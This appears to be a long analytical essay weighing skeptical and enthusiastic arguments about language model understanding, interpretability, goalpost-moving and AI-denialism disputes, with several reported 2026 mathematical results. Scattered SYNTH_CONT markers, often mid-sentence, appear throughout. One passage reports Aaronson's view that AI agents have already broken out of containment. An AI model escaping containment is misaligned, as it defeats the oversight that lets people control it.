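The conclusion follows from the premises. The first premise was true of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and still describes much of how developers train newer models. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which its proponents seldom defend. The second premise also covers three abilities that need different evidence. Other people can check a discovery, and new problems can at least partly test reasoning, but whether a model understands depends on what the speaker means by "understand".

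This argument leaves out the mechanism it appears to rely on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, how they act on one another, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. "It learned by predicting text" only describes how the system came about. To defend the second premise, skeptics have to show either that text lacks something understanding needs or that this kind of training can't produce the right parts, and they have tried to show both.

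### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that text alone does not contain enough information to learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies by spotting patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

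The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

The argument behind the story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation that pairs expressions with the communicative intents they can evoke. An intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Because the training text contains only expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of it can teach a model how expressions connect to intents.

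Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that no model trained only to predict text could do such sums. That prediction failed the same year, when OpenAI's GPT-3, which was also trained only to predict text, got nearly all two-digit additions right.

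Another part of the argument can't be tested. Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without ever seeing a translation. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who can respond to every success in this way is making a claim about meaning that no test score could refute. That claim may still be right, since a model that gives good advice about bears has never encountered one, but it no longer implies that A would be eaten.

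They also exempted systems that learn from more than text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with words, or from unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should produce for a given input. Developers now train frontier models on images and on the results of running code, so the original argument doesn't apply to these models without further premises.

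### Stochastic parrots and the term "AI"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about harms, such as biased output and training data too large to document. It is best known for describing a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities "but without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that human readers supply the coherence they find in the model's output. People make sense of language by imagining what its author believes and intends, and they do this automatically even when a text has no author.

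Readers tend to imagine an author behind a model's text, which is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes in conversation. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a model-written program that passes its tests, because the test results don't depend on anyone imagining an author.

The same paper denies that a model's text is grounded in "communicative intent" or "any model of the world". No test score could settle whether a model has intentions in the full human sense. But researchers can look for "a model of the world" if the phrase means an internal record of how things stand, and have already done so.

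Skeptics of this school have also run useful tests. Bender and Koller describe one of BERT, a Google language model that had done surprisingly well at judging arguments. Researchers added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. This shows that BERT had relied on those words as a shortcut on that test. Researchers would need to repeat the test on other language models before extending the finding to them.

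Bender (2026) argues in a later encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She calls it a marketing term from the start, because John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a grant proposal. The term now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and produce text, and using one name for all of them suggests that a single flexible machine does everything. The warning is useful because a success in protein research is not evidence about what chatbots can do. But Bender also describes these systems as separate and purpose-built, which no longer fits many of them. One chatbot can now translate, write programs and describe photographs.

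In a footnote, Bender makes a stronger demand. Developers infer capabilities from scores on a limited set of tasks, and she considers such claims unsupported unless a theory explains how the system gets its results. That standard is too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Repeated success on new tasks is good evidence that a system will do well on similar tasks, though a theory would help in judging how well it will do on different ones.

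### Marcus on generalization beyond the training data

Marcus doubts that this kind of training produces the right parts. In 1998 he published a demonstration with a small neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable weights. He trained it to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees 0010 copied as 0010 and 1000 as 1000 will expect 1111 to give 1111, but the network gave 1110. It had learned each digit separately, and the last digit was 0 in every training example.

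Marcus concluded that such networks handle cases that fall between their training examples but don't learn rules, such as "the output equals the input", that apply to any input. He has since made the same objection to language models, predicting that they will fail on problems too unlike their training data.

Critics who say that language models fail on problems too unlike their training data are predicting observable failures, and they have often been right. But it is hard to say in advance which problems those are, because developers rarely publish the training data. If a critic decides after each success that the training data must have included something similar, the prediction becomes impossible to test.

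The evidence so far is mixed. In a June 2026 blog post, kripken, who has a background in computer science and neuroscience, reports that a language model correctly summarised a scene about a fantasy character called Crevyzik. He expects it to do as well with any other made-up name, as if names were variables in algebra. The example doesn't cleanly refute Marcus, because a model processes an unfamiliar name as a series of familiar fragments, whereas a final 1 was entirely new to his network. kripken also cites an earlier study by Mirzadeh, a lead author on Apple's Hanoi paper. Models coped well when the researchers changed the names in school mathematics problems, but noticeably less well when they changed the numbers, which wouldn't affect a model that had fully learned the method.

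AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and its training text can't have contained the proof because the proof didn't exist yet. Like a good deal of human mathematics, the proof could still be called a recombination of known methods.

### LeCun on world models and learning from few examples

LeCun objects to both the data language models are trained on and their design. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, by which he means a component that predicts the results of the system's possible actions so that it can plan. He also thinks language models learn far too slowly, whereas a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from text.

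In January 2022 LeCun made an unusually clear prediction on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He believed that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Text evidently contains more information about the physical world than he had assumed. His failed prediction doesn't refute his broader view, though, because a system that can describe how to load a dishwasher may still be unable to guide a robot arm through the task.

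He also argues that small errors add up, as in any long task. This assumes that each token has an independent chance of taking the answer off course, and that the answer can never recover. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. Reasoning models often write more than that and still reach the right answer, so either the error rate is much lower or the assumptions are wrong. Both assumptions are doubtful, since Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors fit their data badly, and a model can correct mistakes in its working.

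His point about slow learning can also be checked by observation, and it is correct about training. But a model that needed a thousand times more examples than a child to learn an ability may still have that ability once trained. Some trained models also learn quickly while doing a task, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson uses the mocking name "justaism" for the common argument that AI can't do anything of great importance because GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot. When someone told Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, he replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilization. He objects that justaism confuses the empirical question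 of whether AI will match people at a task with the philosophical question of whether it truly thinks. A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other.

The joke shows that a true description of a system at one level needn't limit what the system does at another. For example, a chess computer can be accurately described as transistors switching on and off, but it still beats human players. The joke doesn't show that GPT will change civilization.

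Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, challenge the second premise with an analogy. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning we are "just next-child producers". A simple training goal can therefore produce a complicated system. They concede that the world our ancestors lived in may have been richer than any collection of text, and they exempt Bender and Koller's argument from their criticism because it specifies what is missing. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* extends the analogy to the brain, which on some theories learns by predicting its next sensory input. These analogies show that nobody can take the second premise for granted, but they give little reason to believe that predicting text, in particular, produces understanding.

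A better reason is that predicting text well is hard. In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson imagines a skeptic who compares a language model to a table of stored answers. She says a small table is garbage, and a table holding the whole internet is just more garbage. He starts to answer that the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word strings, and even if almost all are nonsense, no table could hold the rest. A model that answers new questions well must therefore be computing something, although the computation may be crude.

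#### What reinforcement learning adds

The first premise has also become less accurate. When a model learns from existing text, training adjusts its weights to raise log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability it gives to the token xₜ that came next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer y, a checker or a human rater gives that answer a reward R(y), and training raises the expected reward, E[R(y)].

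Predicting text and reinforcement learning favour different answers when people are often wrong. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a trick question get it wrong. A model that predicts those texts perfectly will also give a wrong answer 70% of the time. With a reliable checker, reinforcement learning favours the right answer every time, and it can reward a solution that no human has written. So Acemoglu's argument that learning from humans can't lead to better-than-human performance doesn't apply to such training.

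Some readers quoted in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* object that later training only adds layers to a machine that basically predicts text. Hussain and colleagues agree that, as of 2025, training on prediction took up the vast majority of the data and computing power. But that share doesn't show what later training changes. The finished model still produces a probability for each possible next token, so "next-token predictor" still accurately describes its output, but it no longer describes what those probabilities are for.

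### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's internal numbers to work out how it produces its output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes the basic method. Researchers record the activity of each component while the model handles a prompt, then change some of that activity and see how the output changes. They can also copy activity from one prompt into another. Because they alter the activity as well as observe it, the results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

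kripken cites an experiment that bears directly on the octopus and parrot arguments. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could tell from the model's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

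So a system that sees only text can build an internal model of the situation the text describes. But Othello is a tiny world, and Bender and Koller could reply that the network has recovered the structure of the game without knowing what a wooden disc is.

kripken also cites Jin and Rinard, who found that a language model trained on small computer programs kept track of what those programs did as they ran. That is close to something Bender and Koller had called impossible, learning to execute Java from its code alone. But Jin and Rinard's training text included examples of inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller accept as partial grounding.

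Interpretability research also gives skeptics some support. According to Quanta Magazine, models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. Someone who saw a model solve one version could easily be wrong about whether it can solve the next. Researchers have also switched off part of a model and found that other parts took over its work, which makes it hard to tell what any part does.

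### The argument from brains

Enthusiasts have a weak argument of their own:

1. Brains understand, reason and discover.
2. Artificial neural networks resemble brains.
3. So artificial neural networks can understand, reason and discover, or soon will.

The second premise is again the problem, because it doesn't specify how brains and artificial neural networks are alike. A real neuron is a living cell that sends timed pulses, while an artificial one adds up weighted numbers and applies a simple function. Both systems have many connected units that change with experience, but so did GPT-2, which couldn't add three and five.

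A more careful version of the argument relies on measurements showing that the internal activity of some networks can be used to predict activity in a brain that receives the same input. But *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) discusses the objection that how these networks work remains unclear even when they predict neural activity well. A network and a brain may have similar activity because both reflect the structure of the same sentences, but still differ in what they can do.

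Bender also gives a history of comparing the brain to machines. Descartes described the nervous system as hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared the brain to a piano, and later writers compared it to telephone wiring. Each generation seems to have chosen an impressive machine of its day. Her modern examples include Sam Altman, who posted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u" in 2022, and Marcus, who wrote in 2015 that the brain is a biological computer. Marcus can hold that view and still be a skeptic, because a brain and a language model might be very different computers.

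Brains are a fair counterexample to the claim that simple units or simple goals can never produce intelligence, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But brains are not evidence that any particular network is intelligent.

### Wishful mnemonics

Some of these arguments get their force from the names given to programs and their parts. Programmers name the parts of a program to help them remember what each one does. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what the programmer hopes a part will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Another of his examples was the General Problem Solver, an early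 program that solved puzzles. He thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

The test works just as well today. "Attention" is the name of a component that computes weighted averages over earlier tokens. A "reasoning model" writes long working before it answers. If reasoning models had a neutral name, it would still be true that long working helped the ones in Apple's study solve medium-sized puzzles, but whether that working amounts to reasoning would be a separate question that needs evidence. Bender and Koller made a similar complaint about papers that describe models as "understanding" sentences, and asked researchers who use such words as technical terms to define them.

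Skeptics can break McDermott's rule too. When they call a language model a "parrot" or "autocomplete", they name it for what they are sure it can't do. The claim that it only repeats its training data also needs evidence, which is easier to see when the model has a neutral name like G0034.

### Whether anyone understands these models

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that these networks are not mysterious. They reason that engineers know a network's structure because they designed it, and also know what it is for and which mathematical function they want it to approximate. They call claims of mystery "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst", because mystery helps to sell AI. They accept that networks behave unpredictably, but note that some pendulums do too, and physicists understand those. Bender likewise finds it suspect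 when promoters of language models call the models' abilities mysterious, since people can usually understand what they build.

Other researchers reject the comparison with ordinary engineering. Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Developers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of weights. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that you can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works. Gyges similarly argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people understand the mathematics for making networks, but mostly not how the finished networks do what they do.

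kripken replies to Guest and colleagues in detail, using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The top level is the task a system performs, the bottom level is its physical or mathematical construction, and the middle level is the method, or algorithm, by which it performs the task. Imagine playing for money against a chess program. You know that it plays chess, and you can inspect the computer it runs on, but what would help you win is learning that it looks only three moves ahead. For language models, kripken argues, people know the top and bottom levels and very little about the middle.

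In their preprint, Guest and colleagues reply that one unit of a network works roughly like logistic regression, a standard statistical method that everyone agrees is well understood. They ask why understanding one unit shouldn't amount to understanding thousands.

Understanding each unit in a neural network isn't enough to understand what the network can do. Suppose a single unit should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and switches on if the score is positive. The scores for (1,0) and (0,1) must then both be positive, and the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) must both be negative or zero. This is impossible, because each pair of scores adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Three units in two layers can do the task. Someone who understands each of the three still has to work out what they do together, and nobody has done that for the billions of weights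 in a language model.

Guest and colleagues also compare networks to databases and say that what people fail to understand is the data compressed inside. kripken answers with an example from the writer Ted Chiang. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. If a network compresses its data like that, it has learned a method, and researchers need to find out what that method is.

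kripken also relies on proofs that a large enough network can carry out any algorithm, at least when it runs in a loop. These proofs refute the preprint's claim that networks "can only but provide correlations", if it is about what is possible in principle. But they don't show which algorithms training actually finds, as kripken admits.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "understand", and kripken accepts that the preprint uses it in a legitimate sense. But that sense, knowing a network's equations and purpose, leaves out a lot that people want to know. For example, Li and colleagues made discoveries about the Othello network even though its equations and purpose were already known.

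Marketing can't explain all the claims of ignorance either. Wattenberg works at a university. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work", though he might have been expected to advertise his field's progress. The quotation comes from *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that Soares co-wrote to warn about superintelligence. The site's publishers have an interest in making AI sound uncontrollable, but Gao's view is common in his field.

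Some people doubt that a full explanation is possible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the worry that, as models grow more complex, any faithful explanation of them becomes too complex to be useful. But a partial explanation can still be useful. For example, a player who knows that a chess program looks three moves ahead can set a trap four moves deep.

Knowing how developers trained a model is therefore different from knowing what it learned, but the common argument treats them as the same. The claim that a model only combines fragments of its training text is about the middle level, so it needs evidence from experiments on the model. Some enthusiasts draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that since nobody knows how these networks work, they could be conscious. kripken agrees that nobody knows but thinks the conclusion does not follow, because not knowing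 how a system works is no evidence for any particular account of what happens inside it.

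## Accusations of moved goalposts, hype and denial

When a model does something that someone said models couldn't do, that person can withdraw the claim, show that the test was unsound or ask for something harder. Enthusiasts call the last response moving the goalposts, and some call people who respond this way denialists. Skeptics accuse enthusiasts of hype, meaning promotion that claims more than the evidence supports. Each accusation is sometimes correct, but it is about the person making a claim, and the claim itself still needs checking.

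### When a new standard is fair

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for a claim after somebody has met it, without admitting that the old claim was wrong. Suppose Ben had said that no AI would ever write a usable rota. When Ana's AI writes one, he replies that rotas are only arithmetic, and that a really intelligent system would settle an argument between two nurses about Christmas leave. He may be right about rotas, but he has not admitted that his prediction failed.

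*Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, described critics who responded to each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking. Researchers now call this the AI effect. A popular version, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition AI would be impossible, because anything a machine did would stop counting as intelligence.

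The pattern doesn't prove that the critics were unfair, though. People choose a test before they know how a machine will pass it, and the way it passes sometimes shows that the test measured something else. A new standard seems fair if the person proposing it meets four conditions:

1. They admit that the old prediction failed.
2. They point to a fault in the test that others can confirm without knowing the score, which is Franklin's remedy for the experimenter's regress.
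3. They discount failures on the old test as well as successes.
4. They state the new standard before the next result comes in.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does the next one. He says that in 2006 even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. He holds himself to that standard. By his account both have happened, so he accepts that the Singularity, the supposed point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up all technology, has begun.

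Few people in this dispute are as consistent, but Aaronson relies on his memory of what people used to say. The standard was also meant for deciding when to take a prophecy seriously, and meeting it doesn't show that the rest of the prophecy is true.

It is safer to judge a result by a written standard. OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the prize problem, from 2000, accepts a breakdown with such a force, so the result meets the written standard, though a critic might say that OpenAI solved an easier problem because the case without a force is still open.

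### Chess, the Turing test and AGI

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared the machine to an aircraft that flies without flapping its wings. The next year Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. Mounk writes in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that one move shook Kasparov. He had expected the machine to take a tempting short-term advantage, but it found the better move by sheer calculation.

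Hofstadter's revision was fair. He admitted his mistake, and anyone could confirm that the test was flawed, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. A critic who cited the poor play of chess programs for years, and then said in 1997 that chess had never mattered, would have been moving the goalposts.

The Turing test is a harder case. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to adopt a human persona. The prediction came true about 25 years late.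 The interrogators also took ELIZA, a very simple program from 1966, for the human 23% of the time, which suggests that five minutes of chat is a lenient test.

Many people now say that the Turing test measures only imitation. This objection long predates GPT-4.5's result. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with an enormous table of stored replies could pass without any intelligence. Someone who has always agreed with Block can consistently dismiss GPT-4.5's result, but anyone who used to cite chatbots' failures in the test as evidence against them can't do so without admitting that they have changed their standard.

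Companies can also move the goalposts, and they have a reason to make the standard easier to meet. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to a different definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn investors about $100 billion in profit. The definition mattered because reaching AGI would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

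The profit figure wasn't a moved goalpost in the strict sense, because nobody had met the charter's standard, but it measures something different. A company could earn $100 billion from a moderately capable system if enough people paid for it, and could earn nothing from a much more capable one by giving it away. A claim to have reached AGI could therefore meet the contract's definition without meeting the charter's. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This is an improvement, but the panel would still need a definition of AGI to apply.

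Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and in August he said that AGI was not a very useful term. He may be right about the term, but if so, his January statement wasn't very informative, because it relied on that term.

### Musk, LeCun and "superintelligence"

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The machine-checked proof was written in the language Lean, and the organisations behind Lean confirmed it the next day. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the commentator Liv Boeree then joked that the position of a function's zeros now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. Elon Musk replied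 on November 22 that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, and welcomed everyone to the singularity.

LeCun answered that we still don't have level-5 self-driving cars, which need no human driver in any conditions. He repeated his point that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours, while companies such as Musk's have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026).

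Musk's remark is well supported as a claim about mathematics, because nobody had found a proof in 167 years. Alpöge shares the credit because he guided the model at first, but he also wrote that "Claude began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

LeCun's remark is good evidence that AI's abilities are uneven and that driving systems need far more data than people do. NDTV quotes one reply that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training, and LeCun himself has stressed how much a small child learns by looking. Another reply was that superhuman self-driving cars already carry passengers. Those cars run only where and when their operators allow, so they don't meet level 5, but they make the failure look smaller. None of this contradicts the claim about mathematics, and LeCun didn't move the goalposts, because he has used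 the example of the teenage driver for years.

The two men use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Giella gives a common definition, AI with intellect beyond human capability, which doesn't specify whether the AI must surpass humans at one task or at all of them.

| Meaning | Who relies on it | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every person at some demanding task | Musk, if the proof is his evidence | Yes, and at chess long ago |
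| Better than every person at nearly all intellectual work | Many researchers | Not shown |
| At least as good as people at everything, including physical tasks | LeCun | No |

The first meaning is too weak to justify announcing a new era, since chess programs have met it for decades. The third is so strong that an AI that outdid every scientist but couldn't load a dishwasher wouldn't meet it. The former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner avoided the confusion at an NDTV event in October by saying that some models were already superhuman in specific fields and that superintelligence might be a year to 18 months away.

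Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to argue from the first meaning to the second. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues roughly that proving the Riemann hypothesis is the greatest intellectual feat ever, so a system that can do it has enough raw intelligence for nearly any field and lacks only knowledge and context elsewhere.

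This assumes that intellectual tasks lie on one scale of difficulty, so that a system that can do the hardest can do the rest. Driving is a difficult case for Wang's argument, because it has taken many years despite plentiful data. But different systems drive cars, and they must react within a fraction of a second on a small computer. A better test of Wang's argument would be to give the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis ample material from law or medicine and see whether it outdoes the best specialists.

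### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Some skeptics accept that a result is real but hold that it amounts to less than it seems. One such claim in mathematics was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Many conjectures are claims that every object of some kind has a certain property. Proving one requires an argument that covers every object, but a single object without the property disproves it, and a computer can test many candidates. The claim about AI looked plausible in the summer of 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge describes two announcements from one week that July, one that a 30-year-old conjecture was false and the other that Maxwell's 153-year-old conjecture was.

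djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested the claim with a count published on LessWrong in December. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then records which ones mathematicians or AI systems have resolved, when, and how. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

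A separate count gave a similar result. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) classified 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. They report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%.

The claim that AI *mainly* finds counterexamples is therefore false. A weaker claim, that AI finds them more easily than proofs, could still be true. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. If 400 of them were conjectures that have counterexamples, the model would have succeeded on 78 of those 400, or 20%, and on 294 of the other 3,600, or 8%. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the actual rates, because the company hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve. Human results are some evidence against even the weaker claim, since counterexamples made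 up a slightly larger share of the results from mathematicians who worked on much the same kinds of problems.

Ranking by mentions favours famous, easily stated problems and can't measure how much anyone learned from a solution. An earlier attempt to measure the speed of discovery, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), used lists mathematicians drew up beforehand, such as Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. Such lists are shorter, but nobody can suspect the compiler of choosing problems to suit the result. The article still described its metric as crude and AI's contributions as hard to value.

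Another way to play down the new results is to say that they have no practical use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct application, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. Usefulness may well matter to an investor, but someone who used to say that AI couldn't solve open problems can't defend that claim by saying the solutions are useless.

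### Arguments from motive

Both sides often dismiss a claim because of who benefits from it:

1. The person making the claim gains if others believe it.
2. So the claim is false.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people also gain from true claims. The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that the person's word is poor evidence. Probability theory makes the difference exact. The odds that a claim is true, after someone asserts it, are

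prior odds × P(asserts it | true) / P(asserts it | false)

Suppose you gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, before Anthropic announced it. If the company would have announced it whether or not it was right, the odds stay at 1 to 9. If the company was ten times as likely to announce a correct proof as a faulty one, the odds become 10 to 9, slightly better than even. Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a motive to impress investors, but it also had a strong motive to avoid a mistake that other people could expose within a day using their own computers.

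In Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, the writer first thought that the announcement "could have been pre-IPO", meaning promotion before the share sale, then looked at what the checkers had found and accepted the proof. This approach is sensible because such suspicion does little harm and leads to a check.

A company's interests more often affect what it leaves out. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems, and no data on which of the 4,000 problems they failed to solve. According to Leech and colleagues, the success rate of about 9% was also far below the 45% in an earlier announcement. That rate is still extraordinary for open problems, but a reader who saw only the earlier announcement would have expected a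 much higher one.

The same reasoning applies to everybody else in the dispute. Musk has invested heavily in AI, although here he was praising a competitor's result. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds world models. When Wang called for the industry to leave its "default path", Meta's models trailed its rivals', and a company that is behind might gain if everyone slowed down. Marcus and Bender have written books, as has Soares on the other side.

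One person can even have motives both to attack AI companies and to promote them. Zitron has a large audience for his attacks on these companies, but he also earns part of his living by getting publicity for some of them, according to a Wired profile recommended by Longreads (2025). The Argument, a magazine that has criticised him, started with $4 million in venture capital from backers including the technology billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Patrick Collison (The Nation, 2025). Readers can find a motive for distrusting either Zitron or the magazine, but these motives don't show whose claims about AI are correct.

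A debunking can be as attractive to skeptics as a breakthrough is to investors. On the day of the Riemann announcement, a physics graduate student said she had found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes how accounts with large followings shared her claim, and how she repeated it after the Lean organisations had declared full confidence in the proof. The claim is wrong because the proof passed the checks, not because the people who shared it wanted it to be true.

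### The "denialism" dispute

In *The rise of AI denialism* (2025), Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, argues that AI keeps improving fast by any objective measure and asks why the public believes it is stalling. He thinks society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy". He also warns that AI agents with generated faces will influence people throughout the day, and that denial makes it harder to prepare for this.

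In 1941 C. S. Lewis called this way of arguing Bulverism, which means assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. Rosenberg's diagnosis could be correct for some people, but it matters only once other evidence has shown that they are mistaken. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) makes a similar objection, that calling someone a denialist lets the speaker avoid dealing with that person's views.

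Mounk, a political scientist, is more specific. He finds three forms of denialism in the press:

- **AI is incompetent.** Mounk replies that chatbots rival all but the most gifted people in most fields, though he admits that they make up quotations when he asks them to find one.
- **AI is only a stochastic parrot.** He replies that if chatbots do in moments what takes skilled people weeks, they will change the world however they work.
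- **AI won't have much economic impact.** He replies that large gains need organisations to change first, and that medicine, for example, has strict rules and professionals who don't want to be replaced.

The three claims deserve different verdicts. Later results have refuted the first, at least as a general statement. Mounk's answer to the second is right about capability but leaves open what models understand. The third is a forecast, and economists still disagree about it. Mounk concedes that the promised productivity gains haven't appeared, and his explanation for the delay is close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor give for expecting a slow transformation. Nobody could sensibly call them denialists about capability. Putting all three claims under one name makes an open question look as settled as the first.

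"Denial" fits best when someone rejects a claim despite decisive evidence and gives no reason that bears on that evidence. People who still insist that the Riemann proof is fake come close to this, but people who doubt that AI will double economic growth do not.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, makes a more careful charge against Zitron. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes her description of his "layers of skepticism" about whether AI has any uses, whether those uses have economic value, whether the revenue figures are real, whether adoption will last and whether the market can sustain the spending on data centres. Piper wants skeptics to focus on the weakest parts of the companies' case. Pixel Envy goes further and says that Zitron is not a skeptic, because a skeptic asks questions in good faith and builds a view from the answers, whereas his thinking is now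 closer to conspiracy theory.

It can be reasonable to doubt every link. If the case for investing depends on six independent conditions, each 90% likely, the chance that all six hold is only 53%, so several mild doubts can add up to a serious one. But Zitron tends to assert that every link fails, which requires separate evidence for each one, and some of the evidence is against him. Three AI companies had combined annual revenue of about $30 billion by the end of 2025, which is hard to explain if AI has no uses. His strongest point is that this revenue may not cover the costs.

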